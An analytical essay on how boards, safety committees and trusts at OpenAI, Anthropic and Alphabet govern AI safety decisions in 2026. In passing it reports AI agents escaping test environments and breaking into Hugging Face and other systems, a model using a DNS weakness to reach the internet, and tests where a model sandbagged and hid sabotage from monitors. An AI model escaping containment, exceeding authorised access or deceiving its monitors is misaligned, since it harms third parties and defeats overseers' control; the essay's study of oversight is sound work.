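Christiano's goals clearly differ from those of an ordinary commercial director. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% in the next year and 15% in the next three, though he warned that these figures were subjective and did not come from a model. He thought the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He also wrote that the safety committee's other members, the board and the company's leaders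 took these issues seriously, and that his joining neither endorsed nor criticised OpenAI's safety practices.

He votes only on the Foundation's board and the SSC, which would have five members if all of the earlier ones stayed. He can watch the company's directors decide whether to dismiss a CEO or approve a budget, but he cannot vote with them. An expert in his position may be most useful for knowing what to ask. He can recognise a weak safety test without relying on an executive's summary of it, which directors in 2023 found difficult.

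### From staff tests to the directors

OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework, a set of rules it wrote for itself, to decide whether a model is safe to release. The rules cover a few dangerous capabilities, such as helping to make biological weapons or attack computer systems, and set two thresholds, High and Critical. A model at the High threshold needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the Critical threshold also needs them during development.

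Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, staff test the model and report on its capabilities and the proposed safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior employees, reviews these reports and recommends what to do. The CEO, or someone the CEO designates, makes the final decision on release and accepts any remaining risk. The Safety and Security Committee can see the process, ask for information and review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

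Under these rules, the CEO can approve a release without the SSC, and it goes ahead unless the directors learn enough in time to intervene. The CEO therefore has most of what Aghion and Tirole call real authority, even though the directors can overrule the CEO's decision. If the SSC had to approve each release, management would have to persuade the directors first.

For GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, the staff's part of the process included automated tests and assessments by experts, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Since the model might have seen those flaws in training, staff built another test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In the experts' tests, it broke out of a well-protected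 web browser and went from ordinary user to full control of an operating system.

OpenAI concluded that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Staff then tested its safeguards with requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks. Astra refused 91.5% of them, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Staff also gave both models very hard tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the systems around them. Sol tried this in 56% of tests, and Astra never did.

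OpenAI concluded that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but directors who read this evidence would still have had to judge what was sufficient, because test scores alone can't determine that. Neither *Path to Astra* nor the safety summary OpenAI published at release explains what the Safety Advisory Group recommended or whether the SSC reviewed the decision.

### The training pause after the Hugging Face attack

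The 2026 delays began with a security failure in July. OpenAI was testing AI agents, which are models that can act on computers by themselves, when the agents escaped their closed environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks while it strengthened the isolation and monitoring of its systems.

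It held back some larger reinforcement learning runs for longer, and the biggest of these restarted on August 28. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company had told Axios on August 7 that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra and was pausing internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. This may have been the first time a leading developer publicly slowed a model specifically over its cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

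In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI attributes all these decisions to "we" and doesn't mention its board, the SSC or the Safety Advisory Group. The SSC may have demanded the pause, approved it or heard about it afterwards. But managers with no interest in the mission would also have had good reasons to stop. OpenAI's systems had attacked another company, and OpenAI faced possible legal claims and didn't yet know whether it could happen again. The framework also requires safeguards during development at the Critical level, so staff who followed it would have slowed the work without an order from the directors.

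### The restricted release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released Astra on September 3 but limited its most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers, planning to give more people who defend computer systems access later. The company expected its safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work and, at first, to create more friction for customers than it wanted in the long run.

OpenAI's case for releasing Astra also included unfavorable results. Researchers can often detect a model's intentions by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra was less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information in this reasoning. When researchers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected and could sometimes hide sabotage. OpenAI released it anyway, on the grounds that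 these results came mainly from tests where researchers had asked it to evade monitoring, and that it broke safety restrictions less often overall.

A safety-minded director could have accepted or rejected that reasoning, so the release doesn't show whether the SSC examined the evidence and agreed, objected and lost, or did not look closely. OpenAI again writes only that "we" are releasing the model. It also had an obvious reason for the restrictions that didn't involve directors, because it had just apologised for a cyberattack and would not want its customers to commit others. Christiano can't have influenced the release as an SSC member, since he announced his appointment six days after it.

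### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 20, a research model in training gained limited access to the internet from its restricted network. It exploited a weakness in the handling of DNS, the system that turns web addresses into numerical ones. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

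Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported on September 28 that OpenAI had also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. Of the four decisions, this one is closest to what people hope mission-holding directors will do, because OpenAI withheld a nearly finished product for a safety reason. The decision probably cost OpenAI less than withholding its only advanced model would have, since customers could still buy GPT-6 Astra.

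OpenAI's own account, *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, again says that "we" paused training and held back GPT-6.1 Astra. It also explains that the Safety Advisory Group may review determinations about a model's safety and that the SSC oversees them. This general description of the process gives the directors a role in such decisions, but it doesn't establish that they voted on GPT-6.1 Astra or wanted anything that management did not.

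Altman may well have wanted these delays himself. Three days after the network escape, he told the United Nations Security Council that OpenAI would slow down (Stanciuc, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*, 2026). If he meant it, the SSC had no disagreement with him to win, and the first of the four conditions for directors' influence did not hold. Or he may have said it because he expected the directors, regulators or his own staff to insist on a slowdown.

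OpenAI's staff defeated the directors in 2023, but many employees might now support directors who ordered a delay. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* (Korbak, Wang and Balesni) reports that 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier by early October 2026. Staff support would make a threat against the CEO more credible. However, signing a petition is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a job or a share sale, so the signatures do not reliably predict what staff would do in another crisis.

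### What the directors can learn from staff

OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who had all worked on safety. They then wrote their letter to the SSC, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council, another oversight body. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and had investigated the Hugging Face attack. Balesni had worked with other companies on keeping models' reasoning readable.

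They denied leaking information to the press and said they had acted within the company's norms as they understood them. They wrote that Balesni had coordinated his outside discussions with board members and senior executives. They warned that frightened colleagues would stop raising concerns, and asked OpenAI to avoid any development that would make models harder to monitor. On X, Balesni said he believed the company had fired them for putting safety above its near-term interests, as Chan reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

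OpenAI's research leaders rejected this. According to their statement in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, their investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the letter described, and the firings had nothing to do with raising concerns. They did not publish the evidence, so outsiders can't judge who is right. How the SSC responded is also not public.

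Even if OpenAI had good reason to dismiss the three, the dismissals could leave directors less informed. Outside directors can check a CEO's account only if employees are willing to talk to them, and employees who aren't sure which conversations are permitted may avoid all of them. David Robinson, who had been responsible for OpenAI's safety transparency, resigned the same month and argued in The Atlantic that the company reacts to safety failures instead of preventing them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*.

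OpenAI has also added ways to obtain evidence of safety and stop work. On September 28, it proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers have a safety case before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run. A safety case is a structured, documented argument, with evidence, that an activity is acceptably safe. By November, research jobs in which models act as agents needed an approved safety case. A system called Control Room can stop such a job within 35 seconds of an instruction, according to Raj's *Stopped in 35 secs* (2026).

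These controls could help the SSC, but mainly if it sees the safety cases or helps set the standard for approving them. If management both writes and approves the safety cases, the directors still depend on management's opinion of its own work. The system can put a director's decision into effect in 35 seconds, but it also lets executives restart the job once they are satisfied.

Outside assessors may be a better source of independent information. OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on November 16, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The assessors will get access to some unreleased models, training data and staff. METR will examine alignment and monitoring during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo will place six people inside the company for four months to judge whether models could secretly work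 against their developers.

Apollo plans to publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential details but not to suppress a finding just because it is unfavourable. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the programme falls short of Altman's September pledge to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Even a limited report can help directors, because it gives the SSC information from a source other than the CEO.

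### California's lawsuit

On the same day, California's attorney general sued the company and the Foundation over the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and continued dangerous tests despite evidence that the safeguards were inadequate. It also alleges that agents escaped control more than 80 times during testing, a figure it attributes to OpenAI. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI replied that every major laboratory faces this problem and that it had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

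No committee's formal powers can solve the problem the complaint describes. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it days later, so its executives could not have warned the SSC before then. The SSC's clearest power is to halt a release, but these agents did their damage in tests before any release.

Bonta's office relied on the SSC when it accepted OpenAI's new structure a year earlier. It is now asking a judge to order the company to change how it works, under unfair business practice and public nuisance laws that also apply to companies without mission-holding directors. The complaint quotes a warning about "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term," which it attributes to current and former employees. The same words appear in the statement Christiano published when he joined the Foundation's board.

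## Anthropic's trust-appointed directors

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, was started in 2021 by seven co-founders who had left OpenAI the year before. It has never belonged to a charity, but the founders later gave a trust the power to elect a growing share of its directors. Under the plan, the trustees would eventually choose a majority of the board.

Anthropic's trust-appointed directors gained a board majority in 2026, but lost it less than four months later when one of them resigned. They probably didn't hold the majority when Anthropic made any of three important safety decisions that year.

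### One share and five trustees

In 2021, Anthropic first wrote a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" into the documents for an early funding round. The committee was not due to elect a director until 2023, so in the meantime the company had lawyers look for weaknesses in the plan. The committee became the Long-Term Benefit Trust. It is a purpose trust, so its trustees manage it for a stated aim, which matches the company's, rather than for particular beneficiaries.

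The Trust gets its power from a special class of stock, Class T. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Morley, Berger and Simmerman describe the original plan, which they helped draft as Anthropic's outside lawyers. The trustees would elect one of five directors at first, then two and finally three, as time passed or the company raised certain amounts of money. Anthropic promised that they would elect a majority of the board within four years. It argued that a young company works best when it has few people to satisfy, and that checks matter more as its effects on the world grow. The board later expanded to seven, so a majority now requires four directors.

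The trust has five trustees, who serve one-year terms. Anthropic's board chose the first five after a year-long search, and since then the sitting trustees have chosen new ones, much as the boards of Danish foundations do. They must first consult the company's directors and CEO and consider their views, but the CEO has no vote. Morley and colleagues present the short terms as a way for trustees to re-evaluate one another often. A trustee who falls out with the others can also lose their seat within a year.

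The trustees can ask the company for any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the Trust's purpose. They also receive advance notice of certain major actions. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong that examined the charter in force shortly before Anthropic's stock market listing, gives the examples of transferring a sufficiently capable model and transferring a majority of the shares. Notice gives the trustees time to object or to ask their directors to act, but not the power to veto the action.

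When Anthropic announced the Trust, it wrote that it expected the trustees to concentrate on rare events with very large consequences, and not to intervene in day-to-day decisions or ordinary commercial strategy. One of its examples was ensuring that the company's leaders have reasons to test new models for catastrophic risks instead of prioritizing speed to market. As at OpenAI, much depends on whether people regard a launch date as a safety question or a commercial one.

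### The fourth seat

Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) confirms that directors elected by the Trust will make up a majority of the board. The founders' Class F share normally decides who the other three directors are. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, two of those three directors are Dario Amodei, the CEO, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president and board chair.

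The Trust may not be able to choose all four directors freely. According to Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, which the site compiled partly with AI from other news reports, the Trust elects three directors directly but only nominates the seventh director. The board's nominating committee, which the founders are likely to control, must consent before this director can join or be removed. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, also calls one of the Trust's seats "trickier" than the others.

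The Standard reported that Daniela Amodei sits on the nominating committee. Stock exchange rules normally require independent directors there, but they exempt a "controlled company". Anthropic qualifies as one because the Trust has so much power over its board, and this allows Amodei, the company's president, to help decide on the Trust's nominee.

If Head Topics is right, the trustees can elect three of seven directors on their own, one short of a majority. The founders could hold out for a fourth director they find acceptable, and could later protect that person from removal. Both sides presumably want capable directors, so this wouldn't matter for most appointments, but it would if the trustees wanted a fourth vote for something the founders opposed.

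### Changing the Trust without its consent

Morley and colleagues list three ways to make important changes to the Trust. The trustees and the stockholders can agree to them. The trustees and the company's directors could also do so, but only until the trustees gained the power to elect a majority of the board. A large enough supermajority of stockholders can also make the changes without the trustees.

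Anthropic calls the stockholders' power a failsafe. It argues that nobody had tried such a trust before, that people rarely get a new design right the first time, and that the company needed a way to repair the trust even if the trustees refused. The required supermajority rises as the Trust gains power. Morley and colleagues add that the failsafe protects stockholders against the trustees' actions.

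Neither account gives the percentage. loops found no clause in the pre-listing charter that would let stockholders override the Trust, since even converting the Trust's stock into ordinary shares required its consent. The override therefore had to be in the trust agreement, which was not public in early October 2026.

thezvi concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can now overrule the Trust. Anthropic created another class of stock, Class E, for employees other than the co-founders. It carries votes on a few special matters and no claim on profits, and thezvi writes that employees receive it almost entirely in proportion to the shares they pledge to charity.

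If thezvi is right, the main threat to the Trust now comes from insiders rather than investors. Amazon and Google hold mostly non-voting stock, and the public's shares together carry only 49.9% of the general votes. Under any rule that counts those votes, outside investors would need the founders' help to remove the Trust.

How much help the founders would need depends on the missing percentage. If the failsafe required two-thirds of the general votes, the founders would need 16.6 points beyond the 50.1 from their special share, or about a third of the Class A votes. If it required 85%, they would need about 70% of the Class A votes. The seven founders already hold some of these, because they own roughly a tenth of the company's shares. These thresholds are invented, and the real rule may count votes differently, but two-thirds would be a modest obstacle for popular founders and 85% would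 be a serious one.

Anthropic's case for a failsafe is reasonable, since trustees can make bad decisions. But stockholders could also use it against trustees who are doing their job in ways that hurt the company. The independent directors of Ben & Jerry's lost most of their seats after new eligibility rules took effect. A rule that insiders can rewrite gives similarly weak protection.

Few outsiders can enforce the trust agreement, either. Morley and colleagues write that the company can enforce it, as can groups of long-standing, sufficiently large stockholders. At OpenAI, two attorneys general can go to court if the company breaks the conditions of its restructuring. Anthropic instead relies on stockholders, who have a financial interest in the company, to object if the trustees are too lenient with it.

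### Changes among the trustees

The first five trustees were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and chairs the Trust; Jason Matheny, then head of the policy research organisation RAND; Kanika Bahl, head of the development charity Evidence Action; Zach Robinson, then interim head of the charity Effective Ventures US; and Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who has since joined the OpenAI Foundation's board.

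Of the original trustees, only Shah remained by October 2026. Richard Fontaine runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, and Anthropic noted when he joined that he had worked at the National Security Council and the State Department. In January 2026, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's supreme court who had helped lead a state working group on advanced AI, became a trustee, and Bahl and Robinson left (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic later announced the appointment of Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve.

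Bernanke joined in June and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs in October, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Stubbs belongs to JASON, a group of scientists who advise the American government on national security. Lichtenberg's list of trustees in late October no longer included Cuéllar, and one of the five seats was empty.

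thezvi thinks that the Trust looks like a body for good governance but not for AI safety. The list gives this some support. The trustees in October 2026 had made their careers in global health, national security, economics and physics, and none was known mainly for research on how AI systems could escape control, as Christiano was. They may still care as much about the risk as he does. Adams and Licht's survey found that directors' visible traits predicted their choices poorly, and the same is probably true of trustees. But without Christiano's expertise they will find it harder to judge safety tests for themselves.

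### Four directors and a short majority

The Trust's first two directors were Jay Kreps, a co-founder of the software company Confluent, and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix. Chris Liddell joined the board on February 13, 2026. He had been finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors and a deputy chief of staff in Donald Trump's first White House (Anthropic, 2026). Vas Narasimhan, a physician who runs the drug company Novartis, joined next, and Anthropic said his appointment gave the Trust's directors a majority.

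Anthropic did not say who had elected Liddell, but loops infers that the Trust did, because the other seats were taken. Narasimhan's arrival confirms this, because it gave the Trust's directors a majority of the seven seats, which they could not have had without Liddell.

Kreps resigned in May, presumably because of a conflict of interest, according to loops. His seat was still empty in early October.

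| Period | Directors in office | Elected by the Trust |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 5 | 2 (Kreps and Hastings) |
| From February 13 | 6 | 3 (Liddell joins) |
| From Narasimhan's appointment until May | 7 | 4 |
| From Kreps's resignation until at least October 7 | 6 | 3 |

Narasimhan joined between February 13 and Kreps's departure in May, so the Trust's directors outnumbered the others for less than four months. After Kreps left, they had exactly half the votes. According to loops, the CEO could break a tie if he was a director and had no conflict of interest. If all three of the Trust's directors had voted for a delay that the Amodeis and the investors' director, Yasmin Razavi, opposed, Dario Amodei would have broken the tie as CEO.

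The trustees could have changed this by filling the seat. Perhaps they hadn't found the right person, or didn't expect a dispute in which they would need a fourth vote. Either way, a director who knows the trustees can add a colleague has a little more bargaining power than the current votes alone would provide.

Most of these directors' experience is in running large businesses, and none made a career in AI safety research, but their experience is still relevant. Narasimhan has overseen the development and approval of more than 35 medicines, in an industry that must show regulators a product is safe before selling it. He may therefore find it natural to ask for proof of safety before a release. But after years of getting products through that process, he may also be quicker than a researcher to accept some remaining risk. Liddell's time in government might make him more alert to national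 security or more anxious for America to stay ahead.

Narasimhan and Liddell make up the board's safety and risk committee, and Hastings is the lead independent director. Directors appointed by the Trust therefore hold the posts where safety concerns would probably reach the board first. A committee of two can also examine evidence more closely than a full board.

### Three safety decisions in 2026

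In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic sets its own rules for the safeguards it needs as its models become more capable. Earlier versions included a pledge to pause development if the safeguards were inadequate. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped the pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

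The Trust's directors had held half of the six seats when Liddell joined eleven days earlier. Even if Narasimhan joined in the days between, the majority this created would have been less than two weeks old, and the company must have started work on such a large revision well before then. A majority of Trust-elected directors is therefore unlikely to have shaped the change, although the Trust's first directors and the trustees could have influenced it earlier.

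A director who cares deeply about safety could have supported dropping the pledge. If a careful company stops while a less careful one continues, it may lose its influence over how the technology develops. Morley and colleagues attribute a similar view to the founders, who believe that Anthropic can lead on safety only if it also leads in technology and sales. But a company under commercial pressure would also find this argument convenient, so the change is hard to use as evidence of anyone's motives, even with a record of how the directors voted.

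Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents. It halted outside evaluations of its models' cyber abilities and, for several weeks, paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which models train. It also planned an independent review with METR.

By then Kreps had left, and the Trust had appointed three of the six directors. Those three may have pressed for the pauses, but ordinary managers would also have had good reasons to stop, as with OpenAI's pause after the Hugging Face attack.

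In September, Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay proposing that AI developers host outside evaluators, coordinate on the pace of progress and cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to hosting evaluators regardless of what its competitors did. thezvi reads the prospectus to mean that the company will take the other steps only if the whole industry does.

The Trust's directors still held half the board seats. In this case there is at least some evidence of who wanted the change, because the CEO argued for it under his own name. He might have talked to the directors or trustees first, but he evidently supported the change himself and had not been outvoted.

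The commitment could still make the directors more effective later. Evaluators working inside the company could give the safety and risk committee an account of a model that doesn't come from the people who built it. This depends on whether the evaluators can speak freely to the directors and how early they see a model.

Anthropic gives two further examples of restraint in its prospectus. It limited access to Mythos Preview, a model with particularly strong cyber abilities, and it chose not to develop products that generate images and video so that it could devote computing power to research and safety. Neither is evidence that the directors had a separate effect, because a founder who wanted to protect the mission might have made both choices, and so might a commercial CEO who feared liability for cyberattacks or preferred to concentrate on the company's best products.

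### Who could stop a release

Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, asked the law professor Kevin Frazier who would have the final say over releasing a powerful but possibly dangerous model. Frazier said he hadn't seen an explicit mandate to defer to the board. The directors have the legal authority to decide, but if the company isn't required to consult them, they would have to learn of a release in time to object. OpenAI's safety committee, by contrast, has explicit power to halt a release.

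The trustees have less direct influence over company decisions than the directors, since they can overcome unwilling directors only by replacing them. That could work in a policy dispute that lasts for months, but it would be too slow for a disagreement over a release planned for the following week, because the new directors would not have time to read the test results.

The trustees' right to information also has limits. The company can withhold material to protect confidential customer data, or if providing it would take clearly unreasonable expense or effort that plainly exceeds the benefit to the Trust. These exceptions look narrow, and the right to ask is broad. The greater difficulty is that trustees have to know something exists before they can ask for it.

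Outsiders have a similar problem in judging the Trust. loops complained that neither the trust agreement nor a separate voting agreement between the company and its stockholders was public, and thought the voting agreement might bind the Trust to appoint directors in certain ways. loops also thought the listing might lead Anthropic to publish both. Publishing them would help answer the questions about the supermajority and the fourth seat, but would not show how the trustees use their powers.

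Frazier called entrusting such consequential decisions to five people a gamble on their character. He also noted that the founders had helped select the first trustees, which might preserve the mission or might make the trustees less independent. Anthropic and its lawyers reply that they wanted both independence and a close working relationship, and that they regard the Trust as an experiment. There must be some way to tell whether an experiment has worked, but outsiders will see very little of the trustees' influence if it is mostly private advice, which Anthropic describes as part of their role.

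### A founder who shares the mission

Even complete board minutes might not show how much the Trust's directors matter, because Amodei often seems to share the goals they are supposed to pursue. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the chance that the CEO's preferred project is also the board's may be high.

Suppose the directors would favour a delay on 100 occasions. A founder-CEO with similar views orders 90 of those delays on his own, and the directors prevail on half of the other ten. The public sees 95 delays, of which the directors caused only five. Now suppose a commercial CEO would order 40 of the delays on his own, and the directors again prevail on half of the rest. The public sees 70 delays, of which the directors caused 30. The directors are equally strong in both companies, but their effect is much easier to detect in the second, even though it delays less often.

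The directors might still be valuable at the first company. One of the five delays could prevent a disaster, and agreement today doesn't guarantee agreement later. Amodei's roughly 245 million shares and options were worth about $27 billion at the opening price of $111.50 on the first day of trading. His 2025 pay, nearly $18 million according to The Straits Times, is so small by comparison that the board can hardly influence his incentives through salary or bonus.

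Amodei's stake is about 1.4% of the company, so he gains or loses roughly $14 for each $1,000 change in its market value. That is about twice Li and Srinivasan's estimate for a hired CEO with a founder on the board. Each co-founder has pledged to give 80% of their Anthropic shares to charity. If Amodei kept only the other 20%, his own gain or loss would fall to about $3 per $1,000, although he might also care about what the charities could do with the rest. Like the OpenAI Foundation's directors, he could then see the cost of a delay as a loss to good causes.

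If the directors disagreed with Amodei, they would face the problem that defeated OpenAI's board in 2023. They could dismiss him with four votes, but he would probably stay on as a director, because the founders' share decides the election for his seat. His successor would then work under a board that included Amodei and was chaired by Amodei's sister. A founder whom Anthropic removes for cause can lose his place in the founders' joint company, according to The Straits Times, but the other six would still control its votes.

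They might also leave with him, as they left OpenAI together in 2020. They now lead much of the company's work, including its computing and part of its research, so many employees might follow. Fear of these departures would weaken the directors' threat to dismiss him.

Money constrains Anthropic's directors less than it constrained OpenAI's old board. Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, so no single investor could quickly leave it short of money. But it had agreed to pay about $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, mostly under contracts it can't cancel, according to a Wall Street Journal report that thezvi quotes. Spread evenly, that is $45 billion to $64 billion a year, and the June reserves would cover two to three years of it without any revenue. The company could easily afford a short pause, but in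 a long one the directors would have to weigh safety against the company's ability to pay these bills.

The balance of power will change as the founders leave. Their special share disappears once the number of founders in the joint company has stayed below three for 90 days, while the Trust's share has no expiry date. The Standard reports that most directors' terms will then be staggered over three years, which makes a hostile takeover harder. A hired CEO might eventually run the company under directors elected by the trustees. A disagreement over safety between that CEO and those directors would be easier to see than one between the trustees' directors and Amodei.

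## Comparing AI developers with different owners and boards

OpenAI and Anthropic both held back AI systems in 2026, but their mission-appointed directors may have had little to do with it. If developers without such directors also delayed products over safety, the directors are a less likely explanation for the two companies' decisions.

### Alphabet's founders and its hired CEO

Alphabet, which owns Google and the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, is the AI developer closest to a founder-director firm. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have been directors since 1998, and Sundar Pichai, a hired executive, became Alphabet's CEO in December 2019. In April 2026 Page had 27.4% of the votes and Brin 25.3%, according to Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026). Most of their shares carry ten votes each, so together they have a majority of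 the votes with about 6% of all shares, not counting any non-voting stock they own.

Alphabet's shareholders elect all ten directors every year and can remove them without cause. Page and Brin could replace the whole board if they voted together, though neither could do it alone. They have only two of the ten votes on the board, so to dismiss Pichai they would have to persuade four other directors or elect new ones.

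Only one director clearly joined after Pichai became CEO. Two others joined the year he took the job, so between 10% and 30% of the board is co-opted. The average share in Coles and colleagues' study was 47%. Both that study and Li and Srinivasan's suggest that a board like this would restrain the CEO's pay.

It is not clear that Alphabet's board did so. Alphabet's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) describes the stock award that Pichai received in March 2026, which is meant to cover three years.

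| Part of the award | Target value | Maximum at grant prices | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet performance shares | $126 million | $252 million | Alphabet's shareholder return compared with other S&P 100 companies, over two and three years |
| Alphabet restricted stock | $84 million | $84 million | Staying in the job |
| Units in Waymo, the driverless car company | about $130 million | about $260 million | Growth in the value of a Waymo unit over three years |
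| Units in Wing, the drone delivery company | about $45 million | about $90 million | Growth in the value of a Wing unit over three years |
| Total | about $385 million | about $686 million | |

Adding three years of his $2 million salary brings the maximum to the headline figure of $692 million. The 34,500% increase reported by Fortune (2026) compares three years of maximum pay with one year's salary. The Alphabet stock in the award has the same target value as in 2022, $210 million, so the actual increase is the $175 million in Waymo and Wing units, or 83%.

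More than three-quarters of the target value of Pichai's award depends on performance, which fits Li and Srinivasan's finding that boards with a founder tie the CEO's wealth to results. They measure this tie by how much the CEO gains or loses for each $1,000 change in the company's value, which is a poor guide to motivation at a company as large as Alphabet. Alphabet is worth about $4.6 trillion, so $210 million of its stock gains or loses roughly 5 cents per $1,000, compared with $7.44 for the median CEO at a founder-director firm in their sample. Pichai's other shares and the performance terms add to the 5 cents. Even on the award alone, a 10% fall in the share price would cost him about $21 million.

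None of the performance conditions concerns the safety of Google's AI models. If Pichai delayed a model and Alphabet's shares fell behind those of other large companies, he would receive fewer performance shares and each would be worth less. The Waymo units might make him more cautious about the safety of Waymo's cars, because a serious accident could destroy much of the units' value.

It is also unclear how much the founders influenced the award. The compensation committee that approved it has three independent members, and neither founder is on it. Shareholders endorsed the company's executive pay in June 2026 with 80.75% of the vote. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), a data vendor's analysis, estimates that support would have been 40.7% without the ten-vote shares. It assumes that all of those shares voted with the board. It calls this assumption conservative, but the assumption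 produces the largest possible gap between insiders and everyone else, so outside shareholders may have been less opposed than the estimate suggests.

### Pressure for speed

In his known interventions in AI, Brin has mostly pushed for speed. By 2023 he was at Google's offices three or four times a week, working with AI researchers and reportedly taking part in some hiring decisions, according to Fortune (2025). In February 2025 he wrote to staff working on Gemini, Google's main family of AI models, that "the final race to AGI is afoot". He recommended a 60-hour week and complained that Google's AI products had too many filters, according to PYMNTS's *Google Co-Founder Pushes AI Team to Work 60-Hour Weeks*. Some of those filters presumably protected users, though others may only have annoyed them.

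Brin was still pressing DeepMind to move faster in April 2026, when he addressed hundreds of its employees at a meeting, according to Reuters' *Google’s DeepMind shakeup reflects drive to make Gemini an AI leader*, which relies on unnamed sources. One source said he had used his standing as co-founder to steer resources towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without human help. Google did postpone its new flagship Gemini model by two months that summer, but reportedly because the model lagged behind competitors in areas such as coding.

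Brin holds no executive title, although he and Page are employees with a salary of $1 a year. He seems to have influenced these decisions by talking to staff rather than by voting as a director. The board's executive committee, which consists of Page, Brin and Pichai, did not meet in 2025. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, Brin has real authority because he knows the work and people listen to him, an advantage that a trust's appointee would struggle to match.

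These accounts are about Brin rather than Page, and they come from a leaked memo and people who may have had their own reasons to talk. Brin might have argued for caution in board meetings that were never made public. But on the available evidence, a founder with great influence over an AI developer used that influence to speed up the work, so there is little reason to assume that founders on boards will protect safety.

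Google also loosened its own rules in February 2025, when it dropped from its AI principles a pledge not to pursue weapons or certain surveillance technologies. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind and led it at the time, announced the change with another senior executive. They did not attribute it to Page or Brin.

Alphabet's board has responded to AI risk mainly by creating a Risk and Compliance Committee in October 2025. The committee oversees legal, policy, reputational and operational risks, has full access to the company's records and employees, and can hire outside advisers without management's consent. Those powers would help directors get information they usually lack. But the committee's duties, as Alphabet describes them, do not include approving or halting the release of a model. The committee met once in 2025, and its three members are also the three members of the audit committee.

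Shareholders asked Alphabet to write oversight of AI into the audit committee's charter. The board opposed the request, pointing to the new committee, and the request got 3.73% of the vote. The founders' extra votes did not decide the result, because *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* estimates that only 11.5% of the other votes were in favour.

### DeepMind's bid for independence

In the years after Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the laboratory's founders negotiated for more autonomy to give it some protection from Google's commercial interests. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that the talks had failed. DeepMind had suggested, among other ideas, a legal structure of the kind nonprofits use, arguing that a single company should not control AI as powerful as the laboratory hoped to build.

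Google owned DeepMind, so it could refuse what DeepMind's founders asked for. The founders had a purpose of their own and knew the research better than anyone at the parent company, but they had no votes to force a decision. The independent directors of Ben & Jerry's, by contrast, had a merger agreement they could try to enforce in court.

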